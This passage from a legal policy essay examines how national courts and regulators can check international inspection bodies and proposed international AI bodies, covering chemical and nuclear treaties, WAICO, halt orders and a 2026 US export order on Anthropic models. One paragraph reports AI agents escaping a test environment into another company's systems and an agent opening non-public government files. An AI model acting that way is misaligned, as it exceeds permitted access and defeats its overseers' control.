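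The government then asks for the owner's consent, which the owner may refuse for any reason. If so, the government can ask a federal magistrate judge for an administrative warrant, normally without the company present. It has to show that the convention covers the site and how the OPCW selected it, but it needs no evidence of wrongdoing. This follows a 1978 Supreme Court ruling on workplace safety inspections, which held that businesses may turn away an inspector who has no warrant, but that a judge may issue one if the agency chose the business under a neutral plan. A company that refuses a routine chemical inspection would therefore probably delay it only briefly.

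A challenge inspection is harder to reconcile with American law. If the owner refuses consent, the Senate's conditions require the government to get a criminal search warrant, which means showing probable cause and describing what it is looking for. The evidence may be another country's intelligence, which that country may not want an American judge to see. The EU authorities had a similar problem in *Kadi*, when they had to defend an asset freeze without the evidence behind it. The government would also have to get the warrant quickly, because the convention requires access within 108 hours of the team's arrival in the country.

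The convention's drafters foresaw part of this problem. In a challenge inspection, a country must give the greatest access that its constitutional duties on searches and property allow. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion in another way. An American warrant requirement is therefore compatible with the convention, even if a judge occasionally refuses to issue a warrant.

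Once inside, inspectors may not examine pricing, personnel or research data unless the convention requires it. The owner decides who takes any samples, and no sample may leave the United States for analysis. Inspectors normally analyse samples on site, but the convention lets them send samples to laboratories that the OPCW has approved, most of which are in other countries. Approved laboratories in the United States could do the work, but other governments would have less reason to trust the result if American laboratories tested whether the United States had kept its promise.

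The act also lets the president deny an inspection of any facility if he determines that the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". He does not need approval from a judge or Congress. The convention lets a country protect its secrets during a challenge inspection, for example by covering equipment or limiting which rooms inspectors see, but the country cannot refuse the inspection altogether. The convention also forbids reservations to its main articles. If a president used this power to block a challenge inspection, the United States would almost certainly be in breach of the convention.

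Congress also addressed the risk that inspectors would steal trade secrets. OPCW officials have immunity and companies could not sue the organisation itself, so the act lets companies claim compensation from the US government for harm that inspectors cause. The Senate gave the OPCW a financial reason to cooperate by requiring the president to withhold half of the American contribution if an official leaked a company's secrets and the organisation would not waive that official's immunity.

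### Did the American exceptions weaken the convention?

Amy Smithson, who studied the convention at the Henry L. Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, and other arms control experts criticised the exceptions. They objected mainly that other governments would claim the same exceptions. A country hiding weapons could refuse an inspection on national security grounds and cite American law. The criticism was sharper because the United States had proposed in 1984 that countries should have no right to refuse such inspections.

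No American president is publicly known to have used the power to refuse an inspection, and there has been little occasion to, because no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. The American exceptions may have discouraged requests, but governments have other reasons not to make them. An inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser and appears to clear the accused, and intelligence agencies may have to reveal how they learned of a site. In 2021, 45 countries suspected Russia over the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. They put formal questions to Russia under the convention instead of requesting an inspection, even though Russia had no statute like the American one.

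The best defence of the Senate's conditions is that they helped to get the treaty approved. It passed by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed, after opponents had stressed the risk of searches without warrants and the loss of trade secrets. Without the conditions, the United States, which had the second-largest declared stock of chemical weapons, might have stayed out. This defence does not apply to the president's power to refuse inspections, because Congress added that power eighteen months after the Senate approved the treaty.

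The delay in implementing the convention had a more measurable effect. Congress did not pass the act until October 1998, and the government took more than another year to issue the rules for industry, so OPCW inspectors did not begin visiting American commercial plants until 2000. Chemical companies in Europe and Japan had been hosting them since 1997. The American chemical industry, the largest in the world, therefore avoided inspections that its competitors faced, even though nobody had used any of the exceptions.

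### An exclusion that the nuclear inspectors accepted

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to build them. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at undeclared sites. The agency responded in 1997 with a model Additional Protocol, an agreement that requires countries to declare more of their nuclear work and give inspectors wider access, usually at 24 hours' notice.

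The United States signed its version of the protocol in 1998 and brought it into force in 2009. It accepted the whole model but excluded any application that would give the agency access to "activities with direct national security significance" or to places and information connected with them. The United States decides what the exclusion covers. Under a 2006 act, private sites have much the same protection as in chemical inspections. The government asks for consent and, if the owner refuses, needs an administrative warrant.

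The nuclear exclusion seems at least as broad as the president's power under the chemical weapons act, since it keeps whole categories of activity outside the inspections. Yet it has caused much less legal difficulty because it is part of the agreement with the IAEA, so the United States does not break that agreement by using it. The president's power exists only in American law, so other members of the chemical weapons convention never accepted it.

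The two treaties also give the United States different roles. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises it as a state with nuclear weapons and does not require it to accept inspections. In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American civilian nuclear facilities to inspection, except where national security was involved. He wanted to reassure countries such as West Germany and Japan that inspections would not put their industries at a disadvantage, and the security exclusion does little harm to that purpose. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention every member has the same duties, so an American exception puts that equality in doubt.

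Critics of the nuclear arrangement see it as one more privilege for countries that already have the bomb. Brazil and Egypt have declined to adopt an Additional Protocol, and both complain that the nuclear powers have not disarmed. A stricter American protocol probably would not have changed their minds, since their complaint is mainly about the weapons. There is no public count of how often the United States has used the exclusion. Officials can apply it when they decide what to declare, so an outsider may never learn that a site was left out.

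### What gave each check its force

The German check worked because ICANN needed the court to enforce its contract. ICANN had no inspectors or police, so if a registrar ignored its contract, it could either go to a judge or cancel the registrar's accreditation. Cancelling would have punished EPAG for following its lawyers' reading of a law that applied to every registrar with European customers. The size of the European market also mattered. ICANN preferred one worldwide policy to different policies in different places, and it would have been much less willing to rewrite its contracts for a privacy law in Norland.

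Becerra could check ICANN directly because he had legal authority over it. ICANN had a contractual right to refuse the sale and had not yet decided when he wrote. If it had already consented, he would have had to go to court to undo a completed sale, using remedies he had not identified. Timing mattered less in Bonn, because the duty to collect data arose again with every new registration.

Inspectors depend on the host state even more than ICANN depended on the German court, because they cannot enter a factory unless the government lets them in. Any country can therefore stop an inspection in practice, whatever the treaty requires. The warrant rules limit this power by having an independent judge decide. They give the company's rights some protection, and most routine inspections would still go ahead. The president's power to refuse has no such limits. It protects American secrets better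 than a warrant does, but other countries cannot tell whether a refusal is honest.

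## What could an international AI body do, and which national checks would reach it?

The AI bodies that existed at the end of 2026 mostly advise and organise cooperation, but researchers have proposed ones that would certify countries, inspect data centres or build models themselves. Inspectors who enter chemical plants and nuclear sites work under treaties with detailed rules on access. How easily national courts and regulators can check an international body depends largely on whether it needs national authorities to carry out its decisions, so a more powerful body is not always harder to check.

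### What existed at the end of 2026

The UN has two AI bodies, which the General Assembly created on 26 August 2025 through its resolution *Круг ведения и условия создания и функционирования Независимой международной научной группы* (2025). One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve as individuals and summarise research on AI once a year. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss the subject. Because there was no treaty, no parliament had to approve either body, and neither can give orders to a state or a company. Governments choose the experts by a vote in the General Assembly. In February 2026 they appointed the first panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

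The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in 2025, has a treaty. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and none had formally announced that it would join before then, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. The full list in RIA Novosti's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* (2026) includes Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but not the United States, Britain, Japan, India or any EU member. Iran, Vietnam, Brunei, Togo and Sudan signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), and the total later reached 38.

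China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation with headquarters in Shanghai. It aims to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI and to keep the technology beneficial, safe and fair. Under a draft that Kazakhstan published, members would work together on governance, standards and safe development, for civilian purposes only (Elgeldina, *Kazakhstan May Become Founding Member of New International AI Organization*). Kazakhstan's ministry invited public comments on the draft until 15 July, and a deputy prime minister signed the agreement the next day, so the comments are very unlikely to have changed the agreement.

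Russia's Foreign Ministry has published the agreement, according to Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*. But China's announcement of the signing and Klerk.ru's summary cover only the organisation's aims and activities. They leave out how members vote, whether decisions bind them, what immunity the organisation has, who settles disputes and how a country leaves. A parliament or court would need to look at those terms first.

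The way Russia joined WAICO suggests that the body's decisions may not bind its members. Russia's 1995 law on treaties requires parliament to ratify an agreement to join an international organisation if the organisation's decisions bind Russia or if Russia transfers some of its powers to it. The Russian government accepted the WAICO agreement by decree instead, so if it followed its own law, it does not think that WAICO can bind it. The 1947 convention on immunities covers only the UN's specialised agencies, and WAICO is not one of them. Any immunity in Chinese courts would therefore have to come from the founding agreement, a headquarters agreement with China or Chinese law.

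It is also unclear whether the agreement was in force by the end of the year. China's legislature approved it on 6 November in a single-sentence decision with no reservation, according to the text in Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Russia published its approval decree on 18 November, according to Sputnik's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026). Klerk.ru gives 26 November as the effective date of both the agreement and the decree, but the date probably applies only to the decree, since many Russian decrees take effect a week after publication. Founding treaties usually need more than two acceptances before they enter into force.

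Members' statements since the signing suggest they want WAICO to spread AI more than restrain it. On 9 November a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman promised practical cooperation and help for developing countries, and said China was the first of the 38 founding members to ratify (Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026)). Preparations for full operation were still under way (EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026)). At WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, Iran proposed a department for AI ethics and asked that all countries get affordable access to computing power and models (Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*). An Iranian official also urged action against military uses of AI, which would go beyond a civilian mandate.

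Russia wants the UN to remain the centre of the global discussion and WAICO to support the talks there, according to a Russian Foreign Ministry statement in Rambler's *Россия присоединилась к созданию новой мировой организации по искусственному интеллекту*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and did not treat WAICO as a rival. The next day, he told the conference in Shanghai that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*.

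Governments in Europe chose a treaty without a powerful organisation. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024) requires each party to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when people use AI. The parties meet in a conference and report to it, but the conference has little power that would need checking. Almost all the checks are national, and each country sets up its own independent oversight. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, and it can leave on about three months' notice.

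### Advice and standards

An advisory panel makes no binding decisions for a court to annul. The closest precedent for the UN's scientific panel is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. In a case that the D.C. Circuit decided in 2012, American companies and states argued that the Environmental Protection Agency had in effect handed its judgement to the IPCC and other outside bodies when it found that greenhouse gases endanger public health. The judges disagreed, because the agency had examined the assessments and drawn its own conclusion from them.

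An AI regulator that relied on the UN panel would probably win a similar case if it could show its own reasoning. A regulator that merely copied the panel's conclusions would be more likely to lose. Either way, the claimant would be suing the regulator, and the panel would not take part. Governments have less say over the panel's text than over the IPCC's, since they approve the summary of each IPCC report line by line. Their formal influence over the AI panel comes mainly from choosing its members.

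National regulators and legislators could soften or delay an AI standard, as they do with Basel standards. But trade law can make an optional standard harder to ignore. Under a WTO agreement on technical rules for products, members must base their own rules on relevant international standards unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. For example, EU rules reserved the name "sardines" for one European species, while an international food standard let sellers use it for others if they added a qualifying word. Peru complained, and in 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the EU, despite the EU's argument that countries had not adopted the food standard by consensus.

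A national AI rule that was stricter than an international standard could meet the same objection. The WTO agreement counts only standards from bodies open to all WTO members. Tehran Times reports that WAICO's agreement stresses that countries can take part regardless of their political system, which might help its standards qualify. The WTO agreement applies to goods, however, so it would affect a medical device that contains AI more readily than a chatbot that people use over the internet. A government that lost such a case could now appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members.

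### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies, checking whether each country's system for overseeing AI met international standards. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to those countries. The proposal borrows from the UN's aviation and shipping agencies and from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a network of governments that sets standards against money laundering.

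Under this plan, national regulators would license and supervise developers, and the organisation would examine only the regulators. A developer that objected to a licensing rule could sue its own regulator at home, but the organisation would have immunity from suit if a treaty created it. A developer in an uncertified country could challenge the import ban in the courts of the country that imposed it, and the developer's government could complain to the WTO.

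If a Norland court ruled for the developer and annulled a licensing rule, the whole country could lose its certificate, and every Norland exporter whose products use AI could lose its foreign customers. The FATF's record suggests that large countries would run less of this risk than small ones. In 2015 the Supreme Court of Canada struck down parts of the rules that applied money-laundering controls to lawyers, because they endangered clients' confidentiality. A year later FATF assessors called the lack of controls on lawyers a significant loophole, but the FATF did not put Canada on its "grey list" of countries under closer monitoring. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an IMF working paper, estimates that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP.

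Certification also conflicts with what WAICO's members say they want, because it depends on withholding markets and chips. Iran's representative in Beijing criticised technological restrictions, and the organisation's main promise to poorer countries is access. A certifying body would more likely come from the countries that control the supply of advanced chips. Many of the countries it judged would then have had no vote on its standards.

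### Inspecting developers and data centres

Belfield (2025) links inspection to chips in a paper whose title begins *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Training the most capable models takes large numbers of advanced chips, which are easier to count than lines of code. He suggests that national regulators should require risk assessments, approval before large training runs, and reports on how data centres are used. An International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor these national systems. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, countries without a certified system could not import advanced chips.

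The agency's inspectors would depend on the host state and its warrant rules, as nuclear and chemical inspectors do. But a court case over inspecting a data centre would differ from one over a chemical plant, because data centre owners often rent computing power to other companies and the records that inspectors want may reveal a customer's work.

American law gives the owner of such records some protection. Los Angeles required hotels to show police their guest registers on demand. The Supreme Court struck down that rule in 2015, by five votes to four, because hotels could be punished for refusing without first having a chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand. A law that made data centres hand over usage records to inspectors would probably need the same safeguard. The safeguard would cause little delay if the inspectors gave notice, but it could defeat a surprise visit.

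The customer is in a weaker position than the owner. It may be a foreign company that learns of the inspection afterwards, if at all. Even an American customer has limited rights over records that someone else holds. If inspectors leaked the customer's secrets, it would need a compensation law like the American one for chemical plants. Without such a law, the agency's immunity would leave the customer with nobody to sue, except perhaps the data centre.

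### Orders to stop

A halt order is a decision that a developer must stop training or deploying a model. Some proposals would instead write the restriction into the treaty itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, would ban training runs above a set size. Legislators could read such a ban before voting on it. If the treaty let a council order particular developers to stop, legislators would be approving the council's orders in advance, without knowing what they would be.

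Most of the national checks depend on who receives the order. If the council orders Norland to stop a developer on its territory, Norland's regulator has to issue its own order. The developer can then sue the regulator on the same grounds as the satellite company and ask the judges to suspend the order while they decide. In the United States the order would almost certainly have to come from a federal agency, given the doubts about letting a foreign body bind companies directly. Litigation would therefore be a stronger check here than it is for advice. Two separate problems are whether judges could see the evidence and how much harm a suspension might do in the meantime.

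Governments can also refuse to comply. In July 2006 the UN Security Council demanded that Iran suspend uranium enrichment, which is probably the closest thing to an international order to halt a technology. The demand was binding, but Iran kept enriching uranium. After the Council imposed sanctions that December, Iran's parliament passed a bill telling the government to reconsider its cooperation with nuclear inspectors. Iran's national institutions checked the Council quite effectively, but the sanctions hurt the country's economy.

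An order addressed to the company bypasses most of this. Euratom, the European nuclear energy community, has been able to issue such orders since the 1950s. In 1990 the European Commission placed the German plant of Advanced Nuclear Fuels under outside administration for four months after the company mistakenly shipped enriched uranium to the United States. The Euratom treaty requires member states to see that such sanctions are enforced, so German authorities could not reconsider this one. The company sued in the European Court of Justice, which dismissed its case in January 1993, about two years after the administration ended.

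That arrangement depends on a shared court that national judges accept. *Solange* and *Kadi* suggest that if a global AI body tried to do the same without such a court, European judges would look for a national or EU measure to review. If there was none, they might refuse to let local authorities help the body. A developer would find it much easier to fight an order addressed to its government.

### Building models together

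Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies develop the most advanced models in a joint public-private project. He argues that this could be safer, more secure and more legitimate than development by large technology companies or single states. Others have suggested copying CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. A joint developer would have a different kind of power, because it would make the technology instead of regulating others. A ministry could not soften the developer's decision to train a model by rewriting a national rule, because there would be none to rewrite.

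Parliaments could still refuse the founding treaty or the yearly budget, and governments could insist on a veto. The uranium enrichment company Urenco is an example of such a veto over a technology with military uses. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in the 1970 Treaty of Almelo to develop centrifuges together. A committee of the three governments supervises the project and decides unanimously, so a parliament that can persuade its own government can influence the whole project. In the late 1970s, Dutch members of parliament pressed their government to insist on stricter safeguards before Urenco supplied enriched uranium to Brazil.

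Urenco consists of ordinary companies, so people can sue them where they are registered. National criminal law also applies. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who later led Pakistan's enrichment programme, had worked for a Dutch subcontractor and taken centrifuge designs home. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because the authorities had not properly served the summons. Pakistan already had the designs, so even a successful prosecution could not have undone the harm.

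CERN is a treaty organisation with immunity, so people who feared its work had to sue governments. Before the laboratory started its largest particle accelerator in 2008, two men asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop American participation, because they thought the machine might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. The judge found that the United States had paid less than a tenth of the construction cost and did not control the project, so the American law on environmental review did not apply. An appeals court added in 2010 that the men had shown no credible threat of harm. The same year, the German Constitutional Court rejected a complaint from a woman who wanted Germany to act against the experiments through its seat at CERN, because she had not plausibly explained how they could cause a catastrophe.

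The physicists had strong evidence that the machine was safe, so rejecting these claims did no harm. A claimant against a joint AI project might have better evidence, including warnings from people who worked on it. But the American ruling on control would still be an obstacle in any country that paid a small share of the project's cost. In a project with thirty members, each government could argue that the decision was not its own.

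### The checks for each function

The table lists the functions from the least to the most powerful, and separates halt orders according to who receives them.

| Function | Points of control that national institutions keep | Who could sue whom, and where | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Choosing and funding the experts, and deciding whether to act on their advice | A company or campaign group could sue the regulator that relied on the advice, at home | IPCC |
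| Standards | Instructing delegates and implementing | A company could sue its regulator at home, and a government could complain to the WTO about another's rule | Basel Committee |
| Certification of countries | Joining and implementing, at the risk of losing the certificate | A developer could sue its regulator at home, or the importing country's authorities there | FATF |
| Inspection | Conditions on joining, warrants, and refusal of entry | The owner could contest a warrant at home, or claim compensation from its government if the law allows | IAEA and OPCW |
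| Halt order to a government | All five, with the largest role for courts | The developer could sue its regulator at home | Security Council demands on Iran |
| Halt order to a developer | Joining and instructing delegates, with little control afterwards | The developer could sue the body, but only in the body's own court if it has one | Euratom sanctions |
| Joint development | Joining, funding, a veto if the treaty gives one, and the host state's own law | Claimants could sue a company where it is registered, or their own government if the developer has immunity | Urenco and CERN |

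A body can move down this table without a new treaty. The FATF began in 1989 as a group that studied money laundering, and published its 40 recommendations in 1990. In 2000 it published a list of 15 countries and territories that it considered uncooperative. The FATF had no treaty to amend, so legislatures had not approved any change in its powers.

WAICO's stated aim of promoting "global governance" is broad enough to allow a similar change. Brazil and South Africa have signed its agreement, and their constitutions normally require parliament to approve a treaty before it binds the country. Legislators there could ask whether WAICO's members can give it new functions by a vote, and whether a country that votes against those functions would have to accept them.

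## How would the AI case differ from trade and finance?

Every function an AI body might take on has a precedent in another field. Experience with bank capital, tariffs and weapons inspections should therefore carry over, unless AI differs in a way that matters to national courts and regulators. Six differences could matter. Decisions may have to come within days, and they may rest on secret evidence. National regulators may lack the expertise to question them. Only a few countries host the leading developers, and a refusal by one of those countries can endanger the rest. Some of the harm is also irreversible.

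### Decisions in days

The Basel Committee spent years on each of its accords, and trade disputes often last more than a year. A decision about AI can come much faster, as an American order of June 2026 shows.

On 9 June Anthropic, an American AI developer, released two versions of one model. It offered Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to selected organisations for defending computer systems. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model, even someone inside the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and that the company could not check users' nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone. The government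 had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation needs (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The department had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export-control bureau, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the Anthropic letter and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

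Very little formal review was available afterwards. People who sue a federal agency usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside unlawful or arbitrary decisions. But a section of the U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure* (2024), exempts export controls from the act's main requirements, including its rules on judicial review. A company could still argue that the order violated the Constitution or that the department had acted wholly outside its powers. In 2025, in a case about storing nuclear waste, the Supreme Court compared the second argument to a "Hail Mary pass", a long throw in American football that rarely succeeds.

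Anthropic negotiated and did not sue over the letter, but one of its customers, Legion, did. Legion is an American company that makes software for lawyers, and its developers in Canada could no longer use Fable 5. It sued in a federal court in Washington on 23 June and called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

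Legion's main argument was serious. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the export-control bureau advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely over the cloud is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law did not cover it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that someone who sends Fable a question never sees the model's code or inner workings, so it is hard to say that Anthropic has handed them any technology. Sawicki's *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (2026) reports that Legion dropped its claims after the government withdrew the order, so no judge ruled on them.

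Congress did not question Kessler until July. Democrats complained that the government was making policy through private letters to individual companies, and a Republican asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler told one member that companies now knew the bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models.

Other fields also require urgent decisions. States freeze assets without warning so that the owner can't move the money first, the OPCW's council has 12 hours to stop a challenge inspection, and regulators often close a failing bank over a weekend. In all these fields, officials act first and courts review the decision later. Courts can also move quickly. The Bonn judges took four days to rule against ICANN. In January 2025 the US Supreme Court heard TikTok's challenge to the law that would ban the app unless its Chinese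 owner sold it, and ruled a week later.

The American exemption of export decisions from court review is also a long-standing choice. In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises the government on agency procedure, recommended that Congress repeal it. ACUS thought courts could review these decisions if Congress designed the review to limit the burden on foreign policy and national security.

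A late victory may be worth less in the AI case. Kadi's money was still in the bank when the UN took him off its list after eleven years. A model can be out of date within months, and Legion argued that a company in its field could not win back ground it lost while the model was off.

### Secret evidence

Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The government does not publish such letters, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes, and outsiders could read this one only because Bloomberg printed it four days later. Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as Russia and China, but he did not say which intelligence uses he feared, and the restriction covered foreigners from every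 country.

The two sides described the evidence differently. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the bypass could help make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the bypass was narrow and had produced only routine defensive work. It gave the same tasks to weaker models, including some from competitors. By its account, many of them found the same software flaws, and every model it tested could write the one working attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic was testing its own defence, and no court examined the results. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre did examine the safeguards, including a new filter that Anthropic trained to block the technique. Anthropic reports that the centre thought the safeguards extraordinarily strong.

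European judges faced the same problem in *Kadi*, where the EU had to defend a listing without the intelligence behind it. Kadi could only deny what governments claimed to know, whereas Anthropic had the model, could repeat the experiment, and probably understood the result better than the officials did. Secrecy should therefore hurt a developer less than it hurt people on the sanctions list, provided the accusation concerns what a model can do. If officials claimed that a foreign agency was about to steal the model, the developer would be in almost as weak a position as Kadi.

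Other people affected by such an order cannot run the experiment at all. Legion was suing over a letter to another company about a product that Legion could no longer access. Developers also treat much of what they know about their models as confidential, which makes the problem worse. Bank supervisors face a similar problem. They inspect banks' internal models in confidence, while the Basel standards and peer review grades are public. That arrangement depends on the supervisors' expertise, which AI regulators may not have.

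### Regulators that cannot judge the decision

The best evidence on capacity comes from *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). The paper covers 19 countries and the EU, none of which hosts a frontier AI developer. It lists each rule or recommendation, as of 30 July 2026, on assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses and reporting serious incidents.

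Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions in the survey had provisions on at least three of these subjects, but only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law. Four in five of the responsible institutions had mandates older than general-purpose AI. Most governments had assigned AI to an existing regulator, such as one for data protection or consumer goods, and few had created a dedicated one. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate models could act on what they found. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the survey required developers to have their models evaluated.

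A national regulator that cannot test AI models would struggle at implementation, the stage where finance has its strongest check. The Fed and the British regulator could soften or delay Basel III because they had studied it closely and knew how it would affect their banks. A regulator that cannot test models would be more likely to copy an AI body's decision word for word or not implement it at all. Its government might also have trouble defending the rule in court, since judges would ask for the regulator's own reasons.

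The figures should be read with some caution because Schwab and colleagues published them in a draft, and the survey leaves out the United States and China, where a halt order would matter most. An old mandate also does not prove that a regulator lacks skill, since the regulator can hire new staff. Older laws can be powerful too. ICANN rewrote its rules because of a general privacy regulation that European regulators enforced without any special authority over domain names. A court does not need engineers to decide whether a company had a hearing or whether a body stayed within its powers.

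Small countries have the same weakness in finance, where many adopt Basel standards that they did not help write and could not easily have designed. A country whose regulator cannot assess an AI model can still control whether its government joins the AI body and how its delegate votes, but it will have more trouble judging the body's individual decisions.

### Few host states, and risks for everyone else

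Schwab and colleagues define an AI "middle power" as a place with some influence over how people use AI but no frontier developer to regulate. Most leading developers are in the United States and China. On 21 September 2026, 22 leaders, including those of Canada, Germany, Australia and Singapore, signed a call for mandatory testing of the most advanced models. Neither the American nor the Chinese leader signed, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*.

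The June order showed how this concentration affects courts elsewhere. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in Washington reports that the order angered Europeans and hurt people who were using the models to defend computer systems. European customers had no European measure to challenge, because the American government had written to an American company, which then switched off its own service. They could have sued in Washington, as Legion did, but foreigners outside the United States generally cannot rely on the US Constitution, so they would have been left mainly with the weak argument about powers.

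ICANN users outside the United States are in much the same position as the Indian fishermen who had to sue the IFC in Washington. But the effect of European privacy law on ICANN shows that a country that doesn't host an international body can sometimes use its market to influence that body instead.

Researchers disagree about whether that would work for AI, and Schwab and colleagues cite both sides. Christoph (2026) argues that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and just give European customers more paperwork, so EU rules need not affect anyone else. Iradukunda (2025) argues that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for AI models apply to the model itself, and that adapting a model for each market would cost too much. Iradukunda's argument seems stronger for safety measures built into the model during training. A rule about who may use a finished model is easier to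 limit to one country, at least if the developer can tell where its users are.

A refusal by a host state also matters to people who never use the model. In July 2026, some AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, the Australian prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had opened non-public files on a government health statistics website, though a review found it had seen no sensitive personal data. Biometric Update notes that such incidents happened during testing, before the systems reached customers. Australia could not have prevented its incident by banning the product.

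Banks export risk too, as the delays to Basel III showed, but a regulator can keep out part of the danger by refusing to license a badly supervised foreign bank. The ozone treaty is a closer parallel to AI, because methyl bromide released in one country thins an ozone layer that protects everyone, and no other country can stop that damage at its border. The D.C. Circuit still treated the conditions set by the treaty's parties as a matter for diplomacy. An American court could treat an AI halt order the same way, and people abroad who faced the risk would have no obvious way to object.

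### Harm that nobody can undo

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy, so once a developer publishes the weights, or a thief takes them, nobody can recall them. This is the strongest argument for letting an AI body act before a court has heard the case.

The argument does not apply to every model. Fable 5 ran on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled, so the company could turn it off within hours and restore it later. Somebody could have done lasting damage with it in the meantime, but the model remained under control. A court can therefore reconsider a ban on such a service because it could reverse a mistaken decision, which it could not do once a model's weights were published.

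Governments have faced this problem with other kinds of information, including the centrifuge designs that Abdul Qadeer Khan took to Pakistan. In 1979 the US government asked a federal judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. American courts almost never ban a publication in advance, but the judge granted the order because wrongly allowing the article might contribute to a nuclear war. The order delayed the article, but the government dropped the case six months later, after another publication printed much the same information.

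Officials could use the risk of permanent harm to justify almost any order, so judges need some way to tell a serious warning from a speculative one. An American appeals court dismissed even a claim that CERN's particle accelerator could destroy the Earth, because the men who brought it had not shown that the threat was credible. If judges required the same of officials who warn about AI, they could act on repeated test results and reject a bare assertion.

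None of the six differences is new, but a halt order could involve all of them at once. That would be unusual, though UN asset freezes come fairly close.

### A halt order in an American court

Suppose a treaty lets the council of an AI body order governments to stop dangerous models. Its members learn from test results and a report by one member's intelligence agency that a model made by a company called Halden can help people attack power grids. Halden plans to publish the model's weights in ten days. The council orders Halden's government to shut down the model and block the release. This scenario is invented, but the legal tests below are real. No court has applied them to such an order, so the predictions about what judges would do are inferences.

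If Halden is American, it has no new legal duty on day 0. *Medellín* and the methyl bromide case suggest that an American court would not enforce the council's order as it stands.

On day 1 the Commerce Department needs its own legal authority to act. Export controls might let it block foreign users, though the June episode left even that unsettled. They do not clearly let it stop American citizens from using the model in the United States. Congress would probably have to pass a law first, so suppose it has passed one requiring the department to halt any model that poses an "unacceptable risk". The department sends its order, and Halden shuts down the service.

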